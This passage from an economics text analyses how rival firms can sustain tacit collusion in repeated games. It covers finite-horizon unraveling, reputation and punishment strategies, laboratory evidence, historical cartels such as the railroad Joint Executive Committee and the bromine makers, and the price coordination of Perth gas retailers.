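| 4 | 3.26 |
| 5 or more | 3 |

Firms that could bring only 3 or 4 truckloads would need far more than a penny, because each would gain $2,000 by cheating even in the last week. Real firms probably would not behave this way over half a cent. But if so small a change can reverse the prediction, backward induction is a poor guide to what firms will do long before the end.

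### Which phase comes first

In Benoit and Krishna's equilibria, firms show restraint first and end with one-shot equilibrium play, so no firm has to hold back in the last round, when no future play depends on it. In the advertising plan, the firms compete first, which moves their market shares to a level at which both prefer a truce, and then show restraint.

A plan might do both, going from competition to silence and back to competition. It would still unravel in the example with five campaigns, because the last campaign has only one equilibrium for any division of the market. The firms would compete in that campaign whether or not anybody had cheated. Such a plan would be self-enforcing only if the firms had something else at stake at the end, or if one of the assumptions behind backward induction failed.

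### An uncertain end

Backward induction cannot start if there is always a high enough chance of another round. Even when the number of rounds is fixed, a small doubt about it can be enough to allow cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that players can cooperate when they always know the number of rounds to within one and almost always know it exactly. The proof uses Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker standard than subgame perfection.

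An open end doesn't guarantee restraint either. In another example from Benoit and Krishna, the chance of continuing falls over time toward one half but never reaches it. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does, and a player who is cheated loses 3. Patient players can cooperate if cheating a cooperator earns 4, but not at all if it earns 5. Raising the gain from 4 to 5 raises the critical discount factor under Nash reversion from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance of continuing eventually falls below 0.6, so the future then matters too little to deter cheating. Because players expect cooperation to fail in those later rounds, it fails in the earlier ones too.

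An uncertain end is the natural assumption for many rivalries, but it fits badly when the end date is public, as when a patent or license expires.

### Firms that ignore small gains

Over 100 weeks of restraint, a truckload firm earns $1.8 million. Cheating in the last week adds $2,000, or about 0.1 percent, so a firm might not bother. Radner made this argument in 1980 in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. In an equilibrium where firms are content to get close to their best possible profit, a cartel can last for any given length of time, provided the industry's life is long compared with the number of firms. If there are many firms and little time, every such equilibrium is close to competition.

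Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, object that Radner measures the gain from the start of the game. By the last week, the firm has already earned most of the $1.8 million, and the $2,000 gain is 11 percent of what it can still earn. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating always gains 1 in the current round. There, a player who judges the gain at the time of cheating will cheat in every round unless it ignores gains as large as 1.

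The objection is much weaker when firms can adjust their actions smoothly. Benoit and Krishna report a result by Chou and Geanakoplos that any tolerance, however small, is then enough to sustain restraint in a long game with patient players. By the same arithmetic as for the penny, two truckload firms that would not cheat for half a cent can bring 3 truckloads each until four weeks before the end.

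The advertising plan needs more tolerance than that because it requires no advertising at all in the last campaign. If any earlier cheating would bring back competition, Firm 1 gains most by cheating in the fifth and last campaign. The gain of 0.17 is about 3.5 percent of its profit over all five campaigns, but 17 percent of its profit in the last one.

### A rival who might always reciprocate

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) still assume that the firms know which round is last and aim only to maximize profit. But they add that firm 2 believes there is a small probability p that firm 1 can only play Tit-for-Tat, copying firm 2's last move.

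An ordinary firm 1 then has a reason to act like a copier, because if it ever cheats first, firm 2 will know it is ordinary and both will compete until the end. Firm 2 also has a reason to hold back. If firm 1 is a copier, both can earn 18 for many weeks, and if it isn't, firm 2 loses only a little before it finds out.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any cheating has an upper limit that depends on p but not on the length of the game. In the truckload game, their formulas imply that both firms hold back as long as more than 3 + 6/p weeks remain, unless they are in an equilibrium that is worse for both than another. If p is 10 percent, cheating can begin only in the last 63 weeks, even if the game lasts 1,000. They acknowledge that their limits are loose, and in one of their examples they expect cheating only in the last round.

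Restraint can hold even if firm 2 has no doubts about firm 1. It is enough that firm 1 isn't sure what firm 2 knows. Firm 1 then keeps pretending in case firm 2 believes it, and firm 2 goes along because doing so is profitable.

Whether the firms cooperate depends heavily on the kind of doubt they have. Suppose firm 2 knows that firm 1 maximizes its profit but is unsure how much firm 1 earns from each pair of actions. If firm 2's profits are common knowledge, the firms never cooperate. If both firms have such doubts, some equilibria involve cooperation and others don't. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that suitable doubts can support almost any outcome, and Benoit and Krishna later found that a single kind of irrational player is enough to support all of these outcomes. The theory explains how cooperation could survive a known last round, but it predicts little without evidence about what firms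 suspect of each other.

### Rules fixed in advance

Firms might also commit at the start to a rule for the whole game. Rasmusen shows that in a prisoner's dilemma, if they choose their rules at the same time, aggression in every round is still the only equilibrium outcome.

Cooperation can work if one firm commits first and the other sees its rule. In a game of ten weeks, firm 1 might commit to hold back until firm 2 cheats and to bring 4 truckloads after that. Firm 2's best reply is to hold back for nine weeks and cheat in the tenth. Firm 1 earns 177 and firm 2 earns 182, while each would have earned 160 by competing. Firm 1 accepts the loss in week 10 because firm 2 would cheat sooner if the rule turned aggressive sooner.

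This works only if firm 2 is sure that firm 1 cannot change its rule. By week 10, firm 1 would very much like to change it, and competitors cannot ask a court to enforce a promise to limit output.

### What people do in the laboratory

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) tested this with students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 matches against randomly chosen partners. A match lasted either four or eight rounds, and everyone knew which.

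In every version, each player earned 51 points in a round if both cooperated and 39 if neither did. In the easy version, a player who cheated a cooperating partner earned 63, and the partner earned 22. In the difficult version these payoffs were 87 and 5, so players had more to gain by cheating and more to lose by being cheated.

Embrey and colleagues also calculated how confident a player has to be in the partner before cooperation is worth trying. The table gives the lowest probability of meeting a cooperative partner at which cooperating until somebody cheats does as well as always cheating.

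| Version | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Students cooperated more at the start of longer games. The main reason seems to be that a longer game offers more to gain from cooperation, while a player who tries it still risks being cheated only once. The two middle rows count against the usual explanation, that people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Those two games require the same confidence, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, although one was twice as long. For the truckload firms, the confidence needed over eight weeks is only about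 8 percent.

With practice, most students came to cooperate up to a certain round and cheat from then on. In the easy eight-round game, 57 percent of play fitted this pattern in the first match and 89 percent in the last. The best reply to a partner who will start cheating in round 6 is to start in round 5, so cooperation should break down earlier as players gain experience. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down did move about one round earlier every ten matches.

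Earlier experiments had seemed to conflict. Selten and Stoecker found that cooperation broke down earlier as people gained experience, but in Andreoni and Miller's ten-round matches the first cheating moved later, from round 1.5 on average in the first match to round 5.5 in the last. Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed five older experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's, and attributed the conflict to two kinds of learning. Players learn to stop cheating at random early in a match, which delays the first cheating, but they also learn to cheat just before their partners do, which makes it earlier. In the easy eight-round game, overall cooperation rose from 48 percent in the first match to 61 percent in the eighth, then fell to 52 percent by the thirtieth, so an experiment with only ten matches would have missed most of the decline.

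Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and used it to simulate 1,000 matches. First-round cooperation in the easy game of eight rounds stayed above 80 percent, though it was still slowly falling. In the other three versions it soon dropped below 10 percent. These are long extrapolations from 30 matches. Real firms seldom go through even a few endings together, so the students' early matches may be a better guide to what managers would do.

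Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly and found that it predicted behavior well. The simulations by Embrey and colleagues give it less support, because removing the most cooperative students made cooperation unravel only slightly faster. People seem to expect cooperation to break down. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players what they thought their partners would do and found the answers generally accurate. Players also expected behavior to develop differently in games with a known end than in games without one.

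The experiments are not encouraging for the advertising plan. A truce over the last four of five campaigns would last about as long as the shorter matches, in which cooperation fell quickly after the first round. The comparison is rough, since the students had no customers who carried over from one round to the next.

Faster reactions would help firms sustain cooperation when they know the last round. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea had pairs play for 60 seconds, with payoffs building up continuously and each player free to switch at any moment. In most versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent, even though everyone knew when the game would end. The rate was less than half as high when players could move only eight times, and nearly as high as in continuous play when they could move every second. If a player can respond within a second,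 a rival who cheats has very little time to profit, and only cheating in the last moments of the game can't be punished.

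## Temporary price wars as punishment

In Varma and colleagues' plan, a limited period of competition comes before the truce. Such a period can also come later, as a punishment for cheating, after which restraint resumes. Nash reversion instead ends restraint forever. Firms lose nothing by threatening this if they can see everything their rivals do, because they never have to carry it out. But if they have to guess what their rivals did, they will sometimes punish one that did nothing wrong, so the length of the punishment matters a great deal.

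### Wars that start without cheating

Suppose the truckload firms can see the market price but can no longer count each other's trucks. When both bring 3 truckloads, the profit per truckload is usually 6. If it drops to 5 one week, the rival may have brought a fourth truckload, or fewer buyers may have come.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model this problem. The price depends on the firms' total output and on a random change in demand that no firm observes. The firms choose a trigger price and keep their output low while the market price is at or above it. When the price falls below it, they play the one-shot Nash equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the price does, and then return to restraint.

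A firm that produces a little more earns more this round but makes a war more likely. Green and Porter describe an industry in which each normal week has a 2.5 percent chance of setting off a ten-week war, or about one war a year. Truckload firms in such an industry would earn 18 a week for 40 weeks on average, then 16 a week for ten, which averages 17.6 a week. During a war, each firm earns 1.6 a week less than this average, so a ten-week war costs it 16. A firm gains 2 by bringing a fourth truckload. If firms don't discount future earnings, the extra truckload is not worth bringing if it raises the chance of a war from 2.5 percent to 15 percent or more. A higher trigger price would catch more cheating but also start more wars when no firm has cheated.

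In this equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to, so when the price falls, every firm knows that weak demand was the cause. They still start a price war, because a firm that restricts its output while the others compete only loses by it, and because every firm would start to overproduce if low prices had no consequences.

Because these wars reduce profits even when no firm has cheated, the most profitable plan usually has firms produce more in total than a monopoly would. Green and Porter note that firms do better to give up some profit in normal times, since a smaller temptation to cheat allows rarer or shorter wars.

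In Green and Porter's model, temporary price wars sustain collusion. Economists had usually seen sudden price wars as evidence that collusion had failed, and some concluded that antitrust authorities could leave such industries alone because competition kept returning on its own.

The model fits tacit cooperation imperfectly, because the firms need the same trigger price and the same length of war, and Green and Porter themselves think it natural to assume an explicit agreement. Farrell argues in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and “Coordinated Effects”* that trigger strategies adopted to deter cheating need careful coordination, but responses without that purpose may not. For example, a firm that cuts its price only because its sales have dropped may deter its rival from cheating without having planned to.

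### How long a war has to last

Bagwell and Wolinsky present a simpler version in which two firms set prices for identical goods that cost nothing to make. In each round, demand vanishes with probability α. Otherwise, buyers take two units at any price up to 1. Each firm sees only its own sales, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it.

The firms plan to charge 1 and sell one unit each. If either sells nothing, both charge zero for the next T rounds and then go back to 1. Let V be the value of this plan to a firm at the start of a normal round. With probability 1 − α the firm earns 1 and the next round is normal too. With probability α it earns nothing and has to wait out a war. So

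V = (1 − α)(1 + δV) + αδ^(T+1)V,

which gives

V = (1 − α) / [1 − (1 − α)δ − αδ^(T+1)].

A firm that slightly undercuts its rival sells both units if there is any demand, and a war follows whether there is or not. Cheating is therefore worth 2(1 − α) + δ^(T+1)V. Neither firm gains by it if

V(1 − δ^(T+1)) ≥ 2(1 − α).

Putting in the formula for V and rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

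2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is 0.8. The left side is then 1.44 − 0.8 × 0.8^(T+1). It equals 0.93 for a one-round war, which is too low, and 1.03 for a two-round war, so two rounds is the shortest war that deters cheating.

| Length of war | Value of following the plan | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 4.17 | 4.47 |
| 2 rounds | 3.93 | 3.81 |
| 3 rounds | 3.77 | 3.34 |
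| 10 rounds | 3.32 | 2.08 |
| For ever | 3.21 | 1.80 |

A price war of two rounds is enough to deter cheating. Longer wars deter it more strongly, but the firms have to fight one every time demand vanishes. Peace lasts ten rounds on average, so two-round wars take up a sixth of the time and ten-round wars half. If the firms could see demand directly, they would never need to fight, and the plan would be worth 4.5.

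The more often demand vanishes, the longer the price wars have to be. With δ still at 0.8, a war must last at least three rounds if α is 0.2 and five if it is 0.3. If α is above 0.375, even a permanent war is not enough, because cooperation would end so soon anyway that a firm has little to lose by undercutting. If demand vanishes half the time or more, restraint cannot be self-enforcing, however patient the firms are.

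Longer wars cost the firms more only if they start just as often as shorter ones. Bagwell and Wolinsky let both firms see a random number after each round and start a war after a bad round only if the number is low enough. In the example, the firms can then fight a two-round war after 87 percent of bad rounds or a permanent war after 31 percent, and both plans are worth exactly 4. So temporary wars can support restraint in the model, but it does not explain why wars should be temporary.

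### The railroad cartel

The best-known test of the theory concerns the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried freight, mostly grain, from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. The committee openly set rates and gave each railroad a share of the traffic, so the cooperation was explicit rather than tacit. This was legal because Congress did not pass the Sherman Act until 1890. But the railroads could cut their rates secretly, so they had the same problem as Green and Porter's firms.

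Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads had switched between collusion and competition. The trade press reported when the cartel was holding together, but Porter doubted these reports, so he also estimated a model in which each week follows one of two pricing rules and inferred from the data which rule applied. To separate changes in demand from changes in pricing, he used ice on the Great Lakes, since grain could also travel by ship when the lakes were open. He rejected the hypothesis that shifts in demand and costs alone explained the price movements. Lee and Porter (1984) studied the same cartel in *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation Information* and also concluded that the railroads had sometimes gone back to competing.

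*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports that Porter's method counts 246 of the 328 weeks as cooperative, compared with 203 in the press reports. By Porter's count, there were no price wars in 1880 or 1883, but wars took up half of 1881 and half of 1885. When Mariuzzo and Walsh reran the regressions, rates for a given amount of grain were about 44 percent higher in the weeks that the press called cooperative, and about 87 percent higher in the weeks that the statistical model classified as cooperative. The 87 percent figure probably overstates the difference, because the model sorts the weeks partly by how high the rates were.

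Estimates differ on how much restraint the railroads achieved between the wars. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) put Porter's results on a scale where 0 means pricing at cost and 1 means pricing like a monopoly. If the railroads priced at cost during the wars, they reached only 0.336 in the cooperative weeks. Three equal firms would reach about the same level in the equilibrium of a one-shot game in which they choose quantities. A later estimate of demand, which the slides also cite, raises the figure to 0.85.

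Ellison (1994) later studied what set off the wars and found "some support" for Green and Porter's theory. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, his results suggest that unexpected changes in demand started the wars, as the theory predicts. Ellison found little evidence that wars followed weeks in which one railroad had an unusually large or small share of the traffic, which might have looked like a sign of cheating. Mariuzzo and Walsh compared grain prices in New York with the prices futures traders had expected, and concluded that surprises in the grain market had triggered the wars.

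Other studies put more weight on the railroads' circumstances. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, point out that the railroads knew they would lose business when the lakes opened to shipping. In their model, the railroads therefore cannot sustain full monopoly pricing while the lakes are still frozen. *The JEC Revisited* suggests that heavy debts made the railroads impatient. A cartel of express companies, which were all creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period.

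Price data can show that the railroads alternated between high and low rates, but not why they did. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, argues that a cartel that keeps collapsing and re-forming would produce much the same data as one that uses price wars to enforce discipline. The railroads' committee may well have been the first kind of cartel, since its own commissioner, Albert Fink, called it a "house of cards".

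Levenstein therefore studied company letters and contracts from another explicit cartel, the makers of bromine, a chemical used in sedatives. The bromine makers had six price wars between 1885 and 1914.

| Price war | Main cause, according to Levenstein | Weeks | Total fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | Bargaining | 22 | 6% |
| 1888 | Monitoring | 12 | 4% |
| 1891–92 | Bargaining | 82 | 39% |
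| 1902 | Monitoring | 6 | 43% |
| 1903 | Bargaining | 21 | 0% |
| 1905–08 | Bargaining | 201 | 57% |

Only two wars came from the kind of uncertainty that Green and Porter describe. Levenstein calls both short and mild, though the price fell by 43 percent in one. In the wars over bargaining, firms knew who had broken the agreement, and some announced that they would break it to get a better share. The letters show that the threat of a price war was a crucial reason to cooperate, but the evidence gives less support to the model's account of why wars happen.

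*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of many cartels, likewise found that price wars often arise from bargaining problems. Members of successful cartels prefer to avoid price wars by monitoring each other, for example through joint sales agencies or regular reports. Firms that cooperate tacitly can hardly set up a joint sales agency, so they may have to rely more on price wars, or on cheating being easy to see in their market.

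### Short, harsh punishments

Fudenberg and Maskin's punishment, in which both firms flood the market briefly and start over if either shirks, can also help impatient firms. Dilip Abreu showed in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) that a single round of this punishment can deter cheating where Nash reversion fails.

Suppose the truckload firms can see each other's output again, can bring any quantity, and have a δ of 0.4. Nash reversion cannot keep them at 3 truckloads each, because that requires a δ of at least 0.53. The lowest output it can sustain is about 3.26 each. The firms could instead threaten to bring 5 truckloads each for a single week after any cheating, which would earn each of them 10 that week.

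| Choice, with δ at 0.4 | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Keep bringing 3 | 18 / 0.6 = 30 |
| Cheat by bringing 4.5, then take part in the punishment | 20.25 + 0.4 × 22 = 29.05 |
| Take part in the punishment, then return to 3 | 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 |
| Bring 3.5 during the punishment, then face it again | 12.25 + 0.4 × 22 = 21.05 |

Neither firm gains by cheating or by avoiding the punishment. A firm accepts a week of lower profits because restraint resumes only after both firms have gone through with the price war.

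Although it lasts only one week, this punishment is harsher than competing forever, which would be worth 16 / 0.6 = 26.7. An impatient firm cares most about next week's profit of 18, which Nash reversion cuts by only 2 and Abreu's punishment cuts by 8. The threat of 5 truckloads sustains full restraint for any δ of at least 9/32, or about 0.28.

No other punishment of this kind sustains restraint at a lower δ. If both firms brought fewer than 5, the punishment would be too mild to deter cheating at such a low δ. If they brought more, a firm would gain too much by cutting back during the punishment. When firms sell identical goods at the same cost and compete on price, punishments harsher than the one-shot equilibrium do not help, because that equilibrium already gives them zero profit.

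Abreu later worked with Pearce and Stacchetti on the case in which firms see only a noisy price. Green and Porter's plan is not generally the best one in this case. Under the best plan, the firms alternate between the best and the worst equilibrium and only ever produce two quantities, according to a passage by Pearce in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010). Bagwell and Wolinsky explain that the firms end a price war and return to restraint when the price falls low enough to confirm that they have been producing as much as the plan requires. They find this less natural than Green and Porter's story, and it is hard to imagine rivals arriving at such a scheme without discussing it.

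### Why not skip the punishment?

The threat of a week at 5 truckloads has the same weakness as the threat to cross the river. When the punishment is due, carrying it out is worth 22 to each firm, but forgiving the cheater and returning immediately to 3 truckloads is worth 30. If the firms expect to forgive, restraint collapses.

Game theorists call this the renegotiation problem. It is especially serious for Varma and colleagues' argument that firms will accept a truce because both gain, since the same reasoning would also justify calling off any punishment that hurts both. The problem also applies to Nash reversion and to Green and Porter's price wars, where the firms even know that nobody cheated.

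Firms that never talk may find it hard to end a price war. But they have already reached restraint once without talking, and doing so again should be easier because both now know what the arrangement looks like.

A better answer is a punishment that the injured firm wants to carry out, as in the example with two markets across the river. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin develop this idea in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation that can arise under it is worse for every player than another that can. The firms then never have a shared reason to jump from one such situation to another.

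In the version of the truckload game with only two quantities, if firm 1 cheats, it has to bring 3 truckloads the next week while firm 2 brings 4. Firm 1 earns 15 that week and firm 2 earns 20, and then both return to 3. Firm 2 carries out the punishment because it would earn only 18 by forgiving. Firm 1 could earn 16 instead of 15 by refusing, but it would then face the same punishment the following week.

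A firm that cheats gains 2 now and loses 3 a week later, so neither firm cheats if δ is at least 2/3. With two weeks of penance instead of one, a δ of about 0.58 is enough. Both figures are above the 0.5 that Nash reversion requires, but the firms can still sustain full restraint. During the penance, the firms could not agree on another plan, because no feasible combination of profits is better for both.

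Explicit cartels sometimes get the same effect with money. Levenstein and Suslow report that these cartels punish cheating with side payments as well as price wars. If the cheater pays the injured firm, that firm has no wish to waive the penalty. Without communication, the cheater would have to give up sales to the injured firm instead, and the injured firm would have to understand why.

Penance also requires the firms to know who cheated. In Green and Porter's model, firms can't tell from a low price who cheated, so a war has to punish everyone equally. Every war is therefore worse for all firms than peace, and Farrell and Maskin's test rules it out. Firms with better information may not need wars. Bagwell and Wolinsky cite a result by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin that patient players can come arbitrarily close to the best joint outcome when what they observe is informative enough. They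 can do this with plans that treat players differently, so that a punishment mostly shifts profits between firms instead of destroying them.

David Pearce proposed a different test in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (1987), one that allows punishments that hurt every firm. Firms that call off one price war should expect to be tempted to call off the next one too. So they should abandon a punishment only for a plan that would never leave them as badly off as they are now. Under this test, firms can carry out a price war if they could not sustain restraint without the threat of something equally bad.

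Suppose the truckload firms can bring any quantity and have a δ of 0.9. Among plans that treat both firms alike, Pearce's test selects one in which each brings 3.11 truckloads and earns 17.98. After any cheating, both bring 4 for one week, then return to 3.11. Full restraint at 3 truckloads narrowly fails the test because it needs a slightly harsher punishment, which the firms would abandon for the milder plan. In the price-setting example with α at 0.1 and δ at 0.8, the test rules out three-round wars because a firm's future profits are worth 1.9 at the start of such a war, but never fall below 2.5 under a plan with two-round wars.

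The two tests also give different results for firms that never cooperate. Constant competition passes Farrell and Maskin's weaker test because it contains no better situation the firms could switch to. It fails Pearce's test whenever there is a self-enforcing form of restraint in which even the punishments leave the firms better off than competing forever. Levenstein observed that researchers had found it hard to settle on reasonable criteria for what firms do once cooperation breaks down. Without such a criterion, the fact that both firms would gain is not enough to show that they will start a truce or end a price war.

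## How rivals move to restraint without an agreement

Two rivals may never reach restraint, even if it would be self-enforcing and more profitable for both. In the truckload game, bringing 4 truckloads each week is also an equilibrium, and the first firm to cut back to 3 earns 15 instead of 16 until the other follows. Without talking, the firms have to settle which one will take that loss, in which week, and how far to cut back. If they can bring any quantity, there are many levels they could settle on, because patient firms could keep to 3 truckloads each, or 3.2, or 3.7.

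Most theories of collusion either assume that firms start by talking or leave open how they start, as *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) points out. Harrington and Zhao's model is an exception. It explains which firm leads and when, but takes the level of restraint as given.

### Leading or waiting

Each firm in the model is either patient or myopic, and only the firm itself knows which. A patient firm's discount factor is high enough for Nash reversion to sustain restraint. A myopic firm cares only about the current round, so it always competes. Restraint can therefore last only if both firms are patient.

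A patient firm can lead, by holding back before it knows whether its rival will, or it can wait. Leading reveals that the firm is patient. The leader holds back for a second week to give its rival time to follow. A patient rival follows that week, and both hold back from then on. If the rival still competes that week, it must be myopic, and the leader goes back to competing for good.

Each patient firm would prefer the other to lead. If a firm knew that a patient rival would lead this week, it would wait, earn 20 instead of 18, and join in a week later. It would lead if it knew that its rival never would, as long as it thought the rival was likely enough to be patient. In the equilibrium that Harrington and Zhao study, patient firms therefore choose at random, each leading with a probability that makes the other equally well off whether it leads or waits.

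Their formulas also apply to the truckload game. Suppose a patient firm has a δ of 0.8, so that competing forever is worth 80 and mutual restraint is worth 90. Each firm initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is patient. In equilibrium, a patient firm then has a 20 percent chance of leading in the first week.

If the rival is myopic, leading is worth 78.2, because the firm earns 15 for two weeks and 16 after that. If the rival is patient, leading is worth 87 when the rival waits this week and 90 when both lead. On average, leading is worth 82.9. If the firm waits, there is a 10 percent chance that its rival leads, which makes waiting worth 92. Otherwise, the two compete for a week and face the same choice again, which makes waiting worth 81.9. On average, waiting is also worth 82.9.

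### What firms learn while nobody leads

Every week in which nobody leads makes both firms more pessimistic, because a patient rival might have led and a myopic one never would. Let α be the probability that a firm's rival is patient, as the firm sees it, and q the probability that a patient firm leads. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the next week's belief:

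α′ = α(1 − q) / (1 − αq).

After the first week, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44. The equilibrium probability of leading also depends on the belief. In this example it is

q = 0.342 − 0.070/α,

so a patient firm leads with a probability of 18 percent in the second week. Repeating the two steps gives the later weeks.

| Week, if nobody has led yet | Belief that the rival is patient | Chance that a patient firm leads | Chance that at least one firm leads |
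|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 44% | 18% | 16% |
| 3 | 39% | 16% | 13% |
| 5 | 32% | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 23% | 4% | 2% |

The last column allows for the possibility that one or both firms are myopic.

A patient firm would stop trying to lead if its belief that the rival is patient fell to 20.5 percent. Harrington and Zhao prove that the belief approaches such a threshold but never reaches it. The chance that a patient firm will lead shrinks toward zero but always remains positive. As it shrinks, each further week without a leader reveals less about the rival, so the belief falls more slowly.

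In Varma and colleagues' advertising plan, the firms set the length of the competition phase in advance. Here, competition is a by-product of learning and lasts until one of the firms happens to lead.

### Willing firms that never cooperate

It may also never end. Harrington and Zhao show that two patient firms can go on competing forever, although neither ever gives up trying.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that neither of two patient firms ever leads. In the truckload example, the odds that a rival is patient start at 1 to 1. If nobody ever leads, the belief that the rival is patient approaches 20.5 percent, or odds of 0.205/0.795 = 0.257. Because a myopic firm never leads, the odds fall in proportion to a patient firm's chance of never leading, so that chance is 25.7 percent. The chance that neither patient firm ever leads is therefore 0.257², or 6.6 percent. About 92 percent of patient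 pairs start restraint within ten weeks, and roughly four in five of the rest never do.

The risk is greater when a manager who leads stands to lose more. Harrington and Zhao give an example in which managers lose pay if their firm earns less than its rival. A manager who leads alone for a round loses as much as each manager gains from a round of restraint, whereas in the truckload game the loss is half the gain. With the same δ of 0.8 and the same initial belief of 50 percent, two patient managers have a 36 percent chance of never cooperating, compared with 6.6 percent in the truckload game. Less patience also makes failure more likely. If δ is 0.7 in the truckload game, the chance rises to 21 percent.

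When leading costs nothing, two patient firms are almost certain to cooperate eventually. Sellers of identical goods who already price at cost are in this position because they have no profit to lose. With a δ of 0.8, each patient seller has a 34 percent chance of leading in every round, however long they have competed.

Firms can sometimes reduce the risk of raising prices first. Harrington and Zhao mention airlines that announced fare increases in advance and, if their rivals did not announce the same increases, withdrew them before selling any tickets at the new fares. A gas station that has to change its actual price takes a bigger risk. They cite evidence from Quebec that a station charging 2 cents a liter more than nearby stations for a few hours can lose 35 to 50 percent of its sales that day.

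The equilibrium with random delay is one of several. In another, no firm ever leads. In a third, every patient firm leads in the first week, which in the truckload example is worth 84.5 to a patient firm, compared with 82.9 under random delay. To use this faster equilibrium, both firms would have to recognize the same week as the time to start. Harrington and Zhao concentrate on the equilibrium with delay because real and experimental markets show delay, so their model does not independently explain why delay occurs.

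### Thursdays in Perth

Firms that cannot talk may still find the same moment to switch to restraint if one stands out. A focal point is a choice that people expect each other to make because it is conspicuous, such as a round number or a particular day of the week. A firm can try to create one through price leadership, regularly changing its price first so that others can follow.

Byrne and de Roos traced how gas retailers in Perth, Australia, moved to restraint without an agreement. They collected 1.6 million daily prices from 687 stations, covering 2001 to the start of 2015. BP had the largest network, with 22 percent of stations, followed by Caltex and the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths. A state program called Fuelwatch requires every station to submit its price for the next day by 2 p.m. and keep that price for 24 hours, and publishes all the prices online. The retailers therefore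 set prices at the same time each day and then see every rival's price, much as in the standard repeated game.

Gas prices in Perth move in cycles. A station typically raises its price by about 11 cents a liter in one day, then cuts it a little each day until the next jump. A station that raises its price first charges more than its rivals until they follow. Before April 2009, the jumps came on various days of the week, and the average length of a cycle ranged from 7 to 35 days.

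In April 2009, BP began raising its prices every Wednesday, and the other chains followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex switched to Fridays, and the other chains except BP did the same. BP kept to Wednesdays for four more months, although this left its prices 10 to 15 percent above its rivals' for two days a week, then moved to Fridays in December. Without a leader, the weekly cycle became unstable, and BP and Caltex fought a price war.

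In one week in March 2010, BP skipped its Wednesday increase and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday. The following week, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all raised theirs on Thursday. BP went back to leading on Wednesdays, but with only some of its stations, so leading cost it much less. By January 2011 it was leading with just 12 to 16 stations.

About ten weeks after that first Thursday, BP again skipped its Wednesday price increase. BP and Caltex raised their prices on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday, so they apparently still needed BP to go first. BP resumed its lead and ran five more tests of this kind. In the next two, Coles and Woolworths raised their prices on Thursday without waiting for BP. BP stopped leading in August 2012, more than three years after it started, and the chains kept raising their prices together on Thursdays.

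At the same time, BP established a second focal point, a price cut of exactly 2 cents a day between jumps. It had tried this for three months in 2009 and returned to it in March 2010. A month later, more than half of the stations in each of the four largest chains were making the same cut. Six cuts of 2 cents take 12 cents off the price each week, so the size of the Thursday jump now determined the margin on every other day. BP gradually raised its Wednesday margin from 14.2 to 17 cents. In at least 90 percent of weeks, the typical Thursday price at each of the other three chains exactly matched BP's from the day before.

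After BP stopped leading, the chains matched each other's Thursday prices less exactly, but they corrected the differences quickly. A station priced 2 cents too high on Thursday usually cut its price by 4 cents on Friday instead of 2. Rivals did not punish small mistakes, so a chain could try a slightly higher price with little risk. Thursday margins continued to rise, from about 16 cents in August 2012 to 19 cents in January 2015.

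Perth's average margin was 4.85 cents a liter before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterward. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because margins also rose in other Australian cities. Relative to those cities, Perth's margin rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents, or 19 to 64 percent, depending on the years and weeks included.

The transition looks more like learning than like carrying out an agreement, although Byrne and de Roos acknowledge that they cannot rule out phone calls between the companies. If the chains had agreed to raise prices on Thursdays, Coles and Woolworths would hardly have missed the second test. They also had to learn something different from what firms learn in Harrington and Zhao's model. The chains in Perth already raised their prices together from time to time, so the uncertainty was mainly about the pattern, which BP had to show the others repeatedly.

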